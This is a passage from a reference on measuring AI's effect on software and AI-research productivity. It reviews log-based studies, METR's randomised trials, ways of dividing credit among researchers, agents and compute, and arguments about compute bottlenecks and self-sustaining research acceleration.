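The term aᵢ gives every person their own baseline, which absorbs skill, role and anything else about them that doesn't change. The term wₜ does the same for every week, so it absorbs holidays and company-wide deadlines. What remains is whether people produce more than usual, for them and for that week, when they use more AI. (Putting the log around the expected number, as a Poisson regression does, lets the analyst keep weeks with no results. Research has a lot of those.)

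The largest study of this kind, *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026), uses 43 weeks of data from 2025 on 16,223 engineers at Microsoft. The researchers measured how often each engineer interacted with Copilot in the code editor, and controlled for hours spent coding and in a web browser. Engineers completed 21% more pull requests in weeks of low use, 39% more in weeks of moderate use and 41% more in weeks of high use than in weeks of no use.

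The person and week terms can't deal with a good week that belongs to one person. An engineer who is well rested, or has reached the easy part of a project, may use Copilot more and finish more for the same reason. The Microsoft researchers looked for signs of this in several ways:

- They replaced coding use with the use of Copilot in programs like Word and Outlook. If enthusiastic weeks explained the result, this should have predicted pull requests too, but the estimates stayed within about 3% of zero.
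- They replaced each engineer's output with that of the engineer's teammates. A shared deadline would have raised both. Teammates' output rose by only 1–2%.
- They looked at large pull requests, which touched seven or more files, in case people were cutting the same work into smaller pieces. These rose the most, by 70% in weeks of high use.

The tests make several rival explanations unlikely, but another result is more ambiguous. Engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' code in weeks of high Copilot use, which Heilman and colleagues take as evidence that people weren't simply swapping reviewing for writing. That's fair, but if people also do more of the work that Copilot mostly isn't doing for them, they may be more productive in those weeks for other reasons. Heilman and colleagues concede that easier tasks or bursts of motivation could still explain some of the pattern.

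The estimate also depends on how the analyst measures use. Murphy-Hill and colleagues applied the same method to command-line agents in early 2026 and counted the days a week on which each engineer used one. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks with three days of use than in weeks with none, and 50% more in weeks with five or more. But engineers have to work at least five days to use an agent on five days, and this model did not control for hours worked. In the Copilot data, counting days instead of interactions raised the top estimate from 41% to 54%, even with hours held constant. Some of the 50% therefore probably reflects how many days engineers worked, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat the pattern as an association.

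For a frontier developer, the bigger difficulty is the delay between the work and the milestone. A pull request often appears in the week somebody writes it, but Petra's filter took nine weeks to get from a small gain to the core training run. A weekly comparison would work for her completed runs, but it would credit her work on the filter to the week Omar copied it, two months after she did it.

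### Before and after first heavy use

An event study aligns people by the date they started using AI heavily and tracks their output before and after. Analysts usually subtract the change in a comparison group over the same months. If heavy starters go from 3 results a quarter to 4, and people who didn't change their habits go from 3 to 3.4, the estimated effect is 0.6 results a quarter. Economists call this difference-in-differences. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that the starters would have followed the same path as the comparison group if they hadn't changed their habits. Analysts check whether the two groups moved together beforehand, but that can't prove they would have continued to.

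He and colleagues applied this design to a company with AI-usage logs starting in February 2025 and 28 months of pull requests, using the logs to date each developer's adoption. The answer depended a good deal on the method.

| Comparison | Estimated rise in pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
| April 2026 against early 2025, all active developers, no comparison group | 109% |
| Each developer before and after adoption, with one shared shift in June 2025 | 42% |
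| The same, with a separate term for every calendar month | 22% |
| Adopters against people who hadn't yet adopted, first method | 18%, not statistically significant |
| Adopters against people who hadn't yet adopted, second method | 14%, significant only at the 10% level |
| Separate month terms, and an effect that grows with use, at April 2026 levels | 46% |

The 46% figure is their main estimate. They say the direction of the effect is more certain than its size, which seems right, though the two cautious methods can't rule out zero effect at the 5% level.

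Those two methods avoid a problem with simpler ones. Suppose Ana starts using agents in January, and her merged pull requests rise from 10 in December to 12 in February and 14 in March. Ben merges 10 a month until he starts using agents in March, when he merges 12. A simple regression partly uses Ana as the comparison for Ben. Both gained two between February and March, so that comparison shows no effect of agents on Ben's output. The remedy is to compare Ben only with people who haven't started using agents yet.

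The new methods produced smaller estimates at this company. He and colleagues think that's because these methods treat a steep company-wide rise in early 2026 as an effect of calendar time instead of AI. Some people the logs counted as non-users may also have been using AI, which would shrink the measured gap. Some tools at the company left no usage logs, and by the end about 90% of all pull requests carried the label for AI-written code.

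This problem would be worse at a frontier developer. At OpenAI, where the median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day, there may be no non-users left to serve as a comparison group. The analyst would have to compare moderate users with heavy users instead, and choose the threshold between them.

People also tend to become heavy users when they are busy. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, point out that developers are more likely to adopt a coding tool when they are unusually active. Suppose AI has no effect on the output of a researcher who completes two results in a normal month. In March her project peaks, she starts using agents heavily, and she completes four. She completes three in April and two in May. Her average rises from two to three after she starts, an apparent gain of 50%. Her output was flat before March, so a check for parallel trends would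 pass.

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and dealt with the problem by choosing comparison developers who were also in a busy spell. They matched each adopter with a developer who had made a pull request on the corresponding date a year earlier and had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks. They used activity from a year earlier because fewer people were using AI privately then. The same analysis of two coding tools unrelated to AI found very small effects, a good sign that busy spells weren't driving the result. However, because the comparison uses an earlier year, if something other than AI made developers in general speed up more in 2025 than in 2024, the method would wrongly count that as an effect of the tools.

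Murphy-Hill and her colleagues studied engineers who used an agent in the week of 5 January 2026. They used the output of engineers who never used one to forecast what these adopters would have merged without it. The adopters merged 24% more than the forecast over the next four months (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened the previous October and found a change of −1.1%, close to the expected zero. The forecast could still be wrong if something else affected only the adopters in the spring, such as a product launch in the divisions where agents were popular.

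### Last month's use and this month's results

An analyst can reduce the chance that results are driving use by relating each month's results to the previous month's use, since a result in May can't have caused agent hours in April. He and colleagues did this using each developer's cumulative AI-written lines through the end of the previous month. After accounting for calendar month, each doubling of that total was associated with about 1.7% more pull requests. They don't claim that the lines caused the increase, because productive people accumulate AI-written lines faster.

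Lagging AI use guards against feedback within the same month but not against anything that lasts longer. A researcher whose project starts going well in March will use more AI in March and April and produce more in April and May. Planned milestones can also raise AI use before they happen. If everyone knows in April that a model is due in June, agent hours are high in April because people already expect the model.

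A useful companion test relates this week's output to next week's use. Future use can't cause present output, so a strong positive link would suggest that something else drives both. In Microsoft's Copilot data, output was slightly negatively associated with next week's use and almost unrelated to last week's. For pull requests, this is fairly good evidence against the idea that productive spells lasting several weeks drive both use and output. The same result would be harder to interpret for research milestones, because AI use may take more than a week to affect adopted changes.

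### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

After all these steps something unmeasured could remain, so a careful study also calculates how strong it would have to be to produce the whole result. If a hidden factor multiplies results by *r*, and is present for a share p₁ of heavy users and p₀ of light users, then with no effect of AI at all

apparent ratio = (1 + p₁(r − 1)) ÷ (1 + p₀(r − 1))

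In the 200-person example, the hidden factor is skill, with *r* = 2, p₁ = 0.8 and p₀ = 0.2. That gives a ratio of 1.8 ÷ 1.2 = 1.5, which is the false gap of 50%.

The formula also works for weeks instead of people. The table below applies it to Heilman and colleagues' estimate of 40.5% more pull requests, and shows how common a hidden kind of "good week" would have to be to account for that increase.

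| A good week multiplies output by | Share of zero-use weeks that are good | Share of high-use weeks that must be good |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0% | 81% |
| 1.5 | 20% | Impossible (over 100%) |
| 2 | 20% | 69% |
| 3 | 20% | 48% |

A factor that raises output by half can't account for the 40.5% finding by itself unless good weeks almost never happen without Copilot. A factor that doubles output could, if it were more than three times as common in high-use weeks. Doubling is plausible, because an engineer who usually finishes one pull request a week will sometimes finish two. But the factor would have to double output without adding coding hours, which the model already holds constant. Good weeks probably explain some of the 40.5%, but probably not all of it. The smallest estimate from He and colleagues, 14%, is much easier to explain this way. A factor that raises output by 50% could account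 for it if the factor were present in half of the developers' months with AI and a fifth of those without.

A calculation like this only shows how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the result. Whether such a factor exists is a matter of judgement, and several weak factors can add up to a strong one. The calculation also assumes that the usage and milestone records are accurate, which would not be true if staff padded their usage.

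### METR's randomised trials

Random assignment removes the need for most of this. METR ran the best-known randomized trial of AI coding tools between February and June 2025, when the tools were much weaker than they are now (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 developers and paid them $150 an hour. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects were mature open-source software averaging 1.1 million lines of code.

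Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Only then did a simulated coin flip decide, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. There were 246 tasks, lasting about two hours on average. Since the same person worked under both conditions, skill cancelled out. And since developers had to define a task before the flip, they couldn't give AI the easy ones or count one job as three. METR then measured

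S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer (95% interval 2% to 39%) when developers could use AI, mostly through the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

| Who estimated it | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists, in advance | −39% |
| Machine learning experts, in advance | −38% |
| The developers, in advance | −24% |
| The developers, afterwards | −20% |
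| Measured | +19% |

So if a task would have taken 100 minutes without AI, it took 119 with it, but the developer believed it had taken about 80, despite having just done the work. Polls like Anthropic's, which ask research staff to guess how much AI increases their productivity, depend on the same kind of judgement.

The trial had only 16 developers, who reported their own times and knew their code so well that they had little to learn from AI. Becker and colleagues listed 21 features of the setting that might explain the slowdown, found evidence that five contributed, and warned against assuming that a slowdown would occur in other settings or with later models.

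METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In February METR (2026) published the raw results, covering more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR called this only very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up, because the developers who valued AI most had stopped cooperating with random assignment.

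Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Others joined, but between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take him 20.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. With AI, six of them take 90 minutes each and the other four take 20. AI cuts the total time from 1,000 minutes to 620, a saving of 38%. If she submits only the six slower tasks to the trial, it measures a saving of 10%.

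Some developers also left tasks unfinished when a coin flip had assigned those tasks to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. People who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken because they worked on other things while they waited. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably led more people to stay away. For these reasons, METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up for these developers.

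A frontier developer that tried to repeat the trial on its own researchers would meet the same resistance. OpenAI's researchers were prepared to give up 30% of their team's compute to keep their coding agents for three months, so few would volunteer to do half their tasks without the agents.

### Comparing logs with experiments

The studies use different units, so the table converts METR's times into tasks completed per hour. (Taking 19% longer means completing 16% fewer tasks an hour.)

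| Study | People and tools | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilman and colleagues | 16,223 Microsoft engineers, Copilot in the editor, 2025 | Each person's weeks compared | 41% more pull requests in high-use weeks |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Microsoft engineers, command-line agents, early 2026 | Adopters against a forecast | 24% more pull requests |
| He and colleagues | 564 developers at one company, 2024 to 2026 | Before and after adoption | 14% to 46% more pull requests |
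| Demirer and colleagues | Over 100,000 GitHub developers, 2022 to 2026 | Matched event study | 180% more commits, 30% more releases |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 open-source developers, early 2025 | Random assignment of tasks | 16% fewer tasks an hour |
| METR, returning developers | 10 developers, from August 2025 | Random assignment of tasks | 22% more tasks an hour (8% fewer to 61% more) |
| METR, new developers | 47 developers, from August 2025 | Random assignment of tasks | 4% more tasks an hour (8% fewer to 18% more) |

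The logs show bigger gains than METR's experiments, but confounding doesn't explain all of the difference. Becker and colleagues cite two other randomised studies in which developers using AI were 21% and 56% faster on exercises set by the researchers. Some experiments that gave AI to developers doing their normal jobs found a clear rise in pull requests, while others found no significant change.

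The studies also measured different outcomes. METR timed a fixed task, while the log studies counted whatever people chose to produce. A developer whose agents work on three things at once might finish no single task sooner and still merge more in a week. Output counts capture that gain, but they also rise when people work longer hours or do work they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing. He and colleagues found that extra working days explained at most a fifth of the rise at their company.

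The kind of code may explain some of the rest. At the same company, adoption was associated with 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022 but 12% more in older ones, a rise too small to distinguish from chance. METR's first trial took place entirely in large, old projects.

Some log comparisons don't try to correct for selection. For example, *Evolving with AI* (January 2026) reports that AI users typed 587 more characters each month than the month before, while non-users typed 75 more. The users' growth was nearly eight times as fast, but people who take up AI may also be people whose coding work is growing for other reasons. The difference should be treated like the 50% in the 200-person example until someone shows that the two groups would otherwise have grown alike.

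None of these studies covered AI researchers at a frontier AI developer. They make it likely that coding agents increase how much code software developers produce, perhaps by 15% to 50% over the first several months of typical use. They provide much less evidence about research results, which come later, depend on compute, and are far fewer.

### Random assignment and staged access

A developer can't sensibly take AI away from half its researchers, but it could randomly choose half of them to get a new internal model four weeks early. In the 200-person example, each half would contain about 50 strong researchers, so both would average about 3.0 results a quarter. Chance would typically leave a gap of around 0.14 results between them, compared with the false gap of 1.2 when researchers chose how much to use AI.

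Staged access alone isn't enough to isolate the effect of AI. Microsoft gave Claude Code to some divisions and individuals before others, but it didn't choose them at random, so the early groups may have already differed from the late ones. Even a lottery for access to a new model would measure only what that model adds to the old one, not what AI contributes as a whole. Colleagues also share code and ideas, so people without access would benefit too and the effect would look smaller. It would therefore be better to randomize access by team.

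Chan and colleagues list trials comparing researchers with and without AI among the measures companies should consider, but note that these take significantly more effort than surveys. A lottery for early access would reduce much of that effort to deciding the order in advance and recording it, since the company has to hand out each new model in some order anyway.

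## How much of a result is owed to researchers, AI tools and compute?

A lottery for early access to a new model would show whether teams get more done with it, but not how to divide credit for their results among the researchers, the model and the computers, since all three contributed. Managers need some such division to decide whether to spend the next million dollars on salaries, agents or processors. Outsiders need one to interpret a company's claim that AI is speeding up its research.

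The share of code that AI writes, which Anthropic puts above 80%, measures authorship. By that measure, Petra's filter is entirely AI's work because an agent wrote all of it, even though a colleague thought of the idea, Petra planned the test and decided that a small gain was worth pursuing, and the test needed the compute for twelve training runs. The share also doesn't measure the size of an improvement. The speedrun record that changed only one setting still saved 5% of the training time.

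### Three questions about one result

Suppose an analyst could score a team's research output for a year under every combination of researchers, AI and extra compute. (The numbers are invented.)

| Who and what takes part | Output |
|---|---|
| Researchers alone | 10 |
| Researchers with AI | 16 |
| Researchers with extra compute | 18 |
| Researchers with AI and extra compute | 30 |
| AI, compute or both, without researchers | 0 |

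Without AI, the team's output would fall by 12, from 30 to 18. A manager needs to know the size of this loss when deciding whether to keep paying for agents.

**How much did AI add if it came first?** If the agents arrived before the extra compute, output rose from 10 to 16, a gain of 6. A before-and-after study at a company that hadn't yet bought the compute would measure this gain. The gain is half the loss because agents are more useful when they have spare processors to run experiments on.

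The losses can't serve as fair shares of the result. Output falls by 12 without AI, by 14 without the extra compute, and by all 30 without the researchers. These losses add up to 56, though the team produced only 30, because output that needs two contributors counts toward two of the losses and output that needs all three counts toward all of them.

This matters for any claim that AI accounts for some percentage of a speed-up. In the example, AI and compute together raised output by 20. Without AI, 12 of that would disappear, or 60%, and without the compute 14 would, or 70%. Either percentage is an honest measure of credit, though together they exceed 100%. METR's estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up therefore doesn't mean everything else accounted for only 20%, unless METR divided the speed-up into shares that add up to 100%.

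The Shapley value divides a result into shares that add up to the whole. Each contributor's share is the output it adds when contributors join one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

| Order of joining | Researchers add | AI adds | Compute adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, AI, compute | 10 | 6 | 14 |
| Researchers, compute, AI | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| AI, researchers, compute | 16 | 0 | 14 |
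| Compute, researchers, AI | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| AI, compute, researchers | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute, AI, researchers | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **19** | **5** | **6** |

Every row adds up to 30, so the averages do too. A quicker method gives the same answer. Researchers get the 10 they produce alone. Adding AI produces 6 more, which requires both researchers and AI, so each gets 3. Adding compute instead of AI produces 8 more, so researchers and compute get 4 each. The remaining 6 requires all three, so each gets 2.

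So AI's credit is 12, 6 or 5, depending on the question, and AI could still have written 80% of the code. The Shapley value is fair in the sense that it gives equal credit to contributors who add the same amount. But it is no use for deciding whether to cancel the agents, because a manager who saw AI's share of 5 and cancelled them would lose 12.

The shares also depend on the zero in the last row of the first table, which means that AI and compute produce nothing without researchers. Agents now run some experiments with little help, so suppose AI and compute could produce 6 on their own. The researchers' share then falls from 19 to 17, AI's rises to 6 and compute's to 7, even though the team's output is still 30.

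Nobody observes most of the numbers in that first table. A developer could estimate them by randomly assigning teams more or less compute, and earlier or later access to agents. An easier method, suggested in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be guesses, but they would cover combinations that never appear in the logs.

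### When AI and people do the same work

The contributors in the example above help each other, but sometimes contributors compete for the same discoveries. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares research to picking apples from a tree. Agents pick the low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the high ones, while people can reach all the apples but pick slowly.

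Suppose half the apples are low. People working alone would pick 60% of the apples in each half. Agents working alone would pick 80% of the low half, or 40% of the tree. Together they pick 92% of the low half and 60% of the high half, or 76% of the tree. Their separate totals add up to 100, more than 76, because they count some apples twice. Removing the agents loses 16 points and removing the people loses 36, which add up to only 52. The Shapley value gives people 48 and agents 28, which add up to 76.

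The order matters in practice as well as in the arithmetic. Agents can make large gains on neglected code but find few easy improvements left after years of human work. The Decoder describes a METR test in which six AI models, each allowed up to $10,000 of compute, worked on a highly optimised version of the NanoGPT speedrun. They made only small contributions, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents' gains levelled off in the low thousands of dollars per run. The same agents would have looked far more valuable if they had started from the May 2024 version.

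### Where the compute goes instead

What a team would lose without something also depends on what replaces it. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August 2026, other models took up about 85% of the processors that Astra-class runs lost. Allocation to Astra-class runs fell by 59.2%, while allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. These changes imply that Astra-class runs had been using about a quarter of the processors, and that total allocation fell by only about 2%.

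OpenAI interprets this as researchers finding other uses for compute that they could no longer spend on Astra. Crediting the Astra runs with everything those processors produced would therefore overstate the runs' contribution. The right credit is the difference between what the processors produced on Astra and what they would have produced on the next best project. That difference may still be large, because researchers presumably had a reason to assign the processors to Astra. OpenAI published the allocations but no results, so outsiders can't tell how large the difference is.

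The same goes for AI tools, because agents run on processors too. If the team in the example gave up its agents, it could run more experiments on the processors they had used. Suppose that raised the output of researchers with extra compute from 18 to 20. The loss from removing AI would then be 10 instead of 12.

A joined dataset would show more experiments on older models in mid-August, and an analyst who didn't know about the restriction might credit the increase to the agents on those projects. To avoid this, the company should store each project's compute allocation and any rule changes with the usage records.

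### Growth accounting

Economists use growth accounting to divide a country's growth among workers, machines and other inputs. They multiply the growth of each input by its share of spending, add up the results, and attribute any output growth above that total to productivity. Cunningham and colleagues apply the idea to research effort, with three inputs: researchers, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI agents.

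growth in research effort = sum of (share of spending × growth of that input)

Here is a year at an invented company. Growth is in natural logarithms because growth rates multiply.

| Input | Share of spending | Grew by a factor of | Share × log of growth | Part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 30% | 1.5 | 0.12 | 12% |
| Compute for experiments | 60% | 3 | 0.66 | 65% |
| Compute for agents | 10% | 10 | 0.23 | 23% |
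| All research effort | 100% | 2.75 | 1.01 | 100% |

Agents account for 23% of the growth on a tenth of the spending, because they grew fastest. Experiments still account for most of it.

Growth accounting uses spending shares because a sensible company buys each input until the last dollar spent on it adds as much research as the last dollar spent on any other. In that case, if an input takes 10% of the money, adding 1% more of it raises research effort by 0.1%. If the company misjudges and pays for agents that achieve little, growth accounting still credits the agents. Cunningham and colleagues accept this and treat spending shares as evidence of what the company believes.

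Little data is available for real companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training frontier models, and another that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. They found no public figures for spending on agents. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, so it started at 1% or less. Chan and colleagues had already urged companies in March 2026 to track how their spending is split between people and compute, and thought governments could collect this data confidentially.

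Improvements in agents' capabilities are also harder to handle in growth accounting than increases in their number. Cunningham and colleagues treat a more capable model as equivalent to more agents. From older research, they estimate that one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is equivalent to roughly 16% to 35% more agents. If agents account for 10% of spending, each point adds about 1.5% to 3% to research effort. They warn that the estimate is out of date and combines two studies of different tasks.

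The leftover productivity is also hard to interpret. In AI, analysts usually attribute any improvement that extra training compute doesn't explain to better algorithms. But Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that algorithms have improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scale and only 1.5 at small scale. In other words, some new algorithms help only companies with enough compute to use them. The gain requires both the algorithm and the compute, so dividing it between them is difficult for the same reason as in the three-way example.

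### Can compute and researchers replace each other?

How much AI can speed up research depends a good deal on whether skilled work can make up for a shortage of compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a company that minimizes its costs raises its compute per researcher by σ%. Compute and researchers are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is 0, they are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

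*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from wages, compute prices and headcounts at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Measuring compute in raw operations gives 2.58, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes. Measuring it in experiments close to the size of the company's largest models gives −0.10. σ cannot be negative in theory, but this estimate is indistinguishable from zero, which would make researchers and compute perfect complements. The estimates differ because compute became much cheaper over the decade, but models grew faster than its price fell, so a full-scale experiment became more expensive.

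The choice between these results rests on 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's research compute that year was nine times its compute for final runs, though the two sources may define research compute differently. A wrong but constant ratio would matter little, but Whitfill and Wu concede that a changing one could badly distort the estimate of −0.10.

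The table gives the growth in research effort when the amount of thinking (by people or agents) grows and compute doesn't, with equal weight on thinking and compute. The 0.83 column uses a value that people on both sides have argued over.

| Thinking grows by a factor of | σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 330 | 32 | 10 | 1 |
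| Without limit | No limit | No limit | 32 | 1 |

Three of the four columns are almost the same for a doubling of research labour, though they differ enormously for a thousandfold increase. Records from a company whose agents had doubled its research labour would therefore hardly help to tell those three apart.

The last row is the basis of the argument that compute will limit AI research. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, examines this argument. At σ = 0.83, an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of only about 30. The essay also quotes Epoch AI's view that there is no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight depend on each other.

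A second argument concerns diminishing returns to research effort. If AI did all the research, progress would keep accelerating if these returns were above 1 and fade if they were below 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI. But these estimates treat labour as the only input that matters. According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, giving compute about two thirds of the weight cuts the returns roughly threefold, which would lower the estimates to about 0.4 to 0.6.

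Other researchers think companies can get around the shortage. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* says that fixed compute would slow progress but that workarounds are plausible. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and might learn to do it better. But they think the limited data rule out an explosion driven by software alone if experiments have to grow in step with the largest models.

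*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute was needed for 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would have been possible under a cap of either eight H100 processors or the number of operations used to train GPT-2. This is good evidence that small teams can have valuable ideas. It is weaker evidence about how to divide credit, because a minor adjustment counts the same as the most important change in the model, and because the companies still had to check that each idea worked at full scale.

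### The part that doesn't speed up

The cooking example at the start of this reference relied on Amdahl's law. Its formula is

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

where *p* is the part of the work that gets faster and *s* is how much faster it gets. If AI speeds up 80% of a project eightfold, a job of 100 hours takes 20 hours for the untouched work and 10 for the rest. That is 30 hours, or 3.3 times as fast.

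The law also shows that the next improvement should come from the other work. Doubling its speed would bring the project down to 20 hours, whereas doubling the agents' speed again would bring it down to 25 and save half as much time.

Human code review became a new bottleneck at Anthropic as staff pushed more code. An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed code changes before they merge. The company also has far more new ideas, tools and simulations than it has the capacity to pursue.

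Amdahl's law assumes that the untouched work stays the same size, but reviewing code may take longer when neither the reviewer nor the person submitting it wrote it. If the 20 hours in the example were all review and grew to 30, the project would take 40 hours and the speed-up would fall from 3.3 to 2.5.

Who deserves credit for the next gain depends on the bottleneck. Once code changes are waiting for review, another good reviewer adds a lot, while another coding agent adds almost nothing. Yet the extra agent would raise AI's share of the code, a figure that doesn't count the reviewer's contribution.

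### Does the loop sustain itself?

AI tools differ from most other inputs because research makes them better. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, which helps researchers find more algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop is strong enough to keep accelerating when nobody adds more people or compute. They multiply three quantities:

- how much algorithms eventually improve for each 1% of extra research effort, which they put at about 1%, since both have roughly tripled each year
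- how much research effort rises for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, for which they have almost no evidence
- how many points the index rises when algorithms improve, which is about 6.5 points for each unit of natural logarithm, or 4.5 points for each doubling

The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1, which requires each extra point to raise research effort by more than about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5). Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

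One estimate is that each one-point gain in AI capability raises research staff's output by about 9%. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI didn't clearly speed up engineering. Anthropic's research staff have since reported producing four times as much with AI, which is about 9% a point, compounded over 16 points. At that rate, a one-point gain in capability would eventually lead to about 0.6 of a point more, then about a third of a point, and so on, for a total of roughly 2.4 points including the first. At 15%, each point would lead to another full point, and the gains wouldn't die out.

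The 9% is probably too high for the past two years. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it covers the researchers' own output, which is only part of research effort. The survey also asked about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. But the loop has probably been getting stronger, so an average since early 2025 may understate its current strength.

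The 15% figure is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and using them changes the threshold a lot.

| Algorithms improve each year by a factor of | Research effort grows each year by a factor of | Gain per point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 15% |
| 3.5 | 3 | 13% |
| 10 | 3 | 7% |
| 3 | 5 | 23% |

With the estimate of 10, the 9% would already be enough. The last row is hypothetical, but plausible if agents have recently made research effort grow faster than the headcount and compute figures suggest. In a METR note (2026), two of the co-authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

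Chan, Winter and colleagues also write that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it isn't an independent finding.

AI could greatly speed up a company's progress without creating a self-sustaining loop, since added staff and compute also contribute. This matters when reading Anthropic's figures, because a doubling of the pace would meet the company's policy threshold if AI plausibly caused it, whether or not progress would keep accelerating with fixed compute and staff.

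### Many people and borrowed ideas

So far the researchers have counted as a single contributor. Suppose they are two teams, one that runs experiments and one that maintains the main training code, and nothing gets done unless both take part. Treating them as separate contributors gives each team 11.2 of the 30, AI 3.5 and compute 4.2. This raises the researchers' combined share from 19 to 22.3 only because they are counted as two contributors instead of one. It is safer to divide credit among researchers, AI and compute first, and then divide the researchers' 19 among the teams.

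This method is impractical for dividing credit among individuals because the Shapley value requires an output for every combination of contributors, which means 8 for three contributors, 1,024 for ten and over a million for twenty. Companies need a simpler rule, such as giving everyone who worked on a change full credit or splitting one credit among them. Petra, Omar and the colleague who suggested the filter would each get one adopted change under full credit and a third of one under split credit. Full credit shows what each person took part in, but adding it up would count one change three times. Split credit adds up correctly but penalises people who ask for help. A company that records each person's role (idea, code, experiments, review, integration) can use whichever rule suits the question and change it later.

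Both rules leave out people whose ideas failed. METR asked two of the speedrun's most active contributors how long their improvements had taken, and their answers came to about 16 hours per 1% speed-up. The Decoder reports that most of this time went into ideas that didn't work. If one researcher tries nine ideas that fail and a colleague who has heard about them succeeds with a tenth, only the colleague will appear in the milestone records.

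Many good ideas come from outside the company. Cunningham and Shetty point out that many speedrun records imported known techniques. One record combined existing methods and cut training time by 32%, another adopted the newly released programming tool mentioned earlier and cut it by 30%, and a third upgraded the underlying software and cut it by 8%. On a log scale, these three make up about a quarter of the contest's total speed-up. The contestants deserve credit for noticing that the techniques would help and for making them work, but they didn't invent the techniques.

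AI makes borrowed ideas harder to trace, because a model may suggest a technique it learned from a published paper, and the session log will show only that the model proposed it. If the researchers would have read the same paper three months later, the model saved them three months. To measure this, a developer would have to record where each adopted idea came from and the earliest date the team could reasonably have found it without AI.

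## Does more AI-written code lead to more sound, finished work?

Dividing credit for a result only makes sense if the result lasts. When an engineer merges a code change, the agent that wrote it and the person who asked for it both look productive. If someone deletes the change two weeks later, the usage logs and the count of merged changes don't change.

Suppose a team merges 100 changes a month and later undoes 10% of them. After it takes up coding agents, it merges 180 a month and undoes 35%. (The numbers are invented.)

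| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes merged | 100 | 180 | +80% |
| Changes undone | 10 | 63 | +530% |
| Changes that survive | 90 | 117 | +30% |
| Reviews per surviving change | 1.11 | 1.54 | +38% |

Merged work rose by 80%, but surviving work rose by only 30%. In general,

growth in surviving work = growth in merged work × (1 − share undone after) ÷ (1 − share undone before)

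which here is 1.8 × 0.65 ÷ 0.90 = 1.3. If the team undid half of its 180 changes, 90 would survive and it would have gained nothing. The last row assumes that somebody reviews every change once. Reviewers also read the changes that don't survive, so each lasting change now costs them 38% more reading.

### Churn, reverts, failures and recovery

Software teams commonly use four measures of work that goes wrong. They distinguish merging, which adds a change to the shared code, from deployment, which puts that change into the live service.

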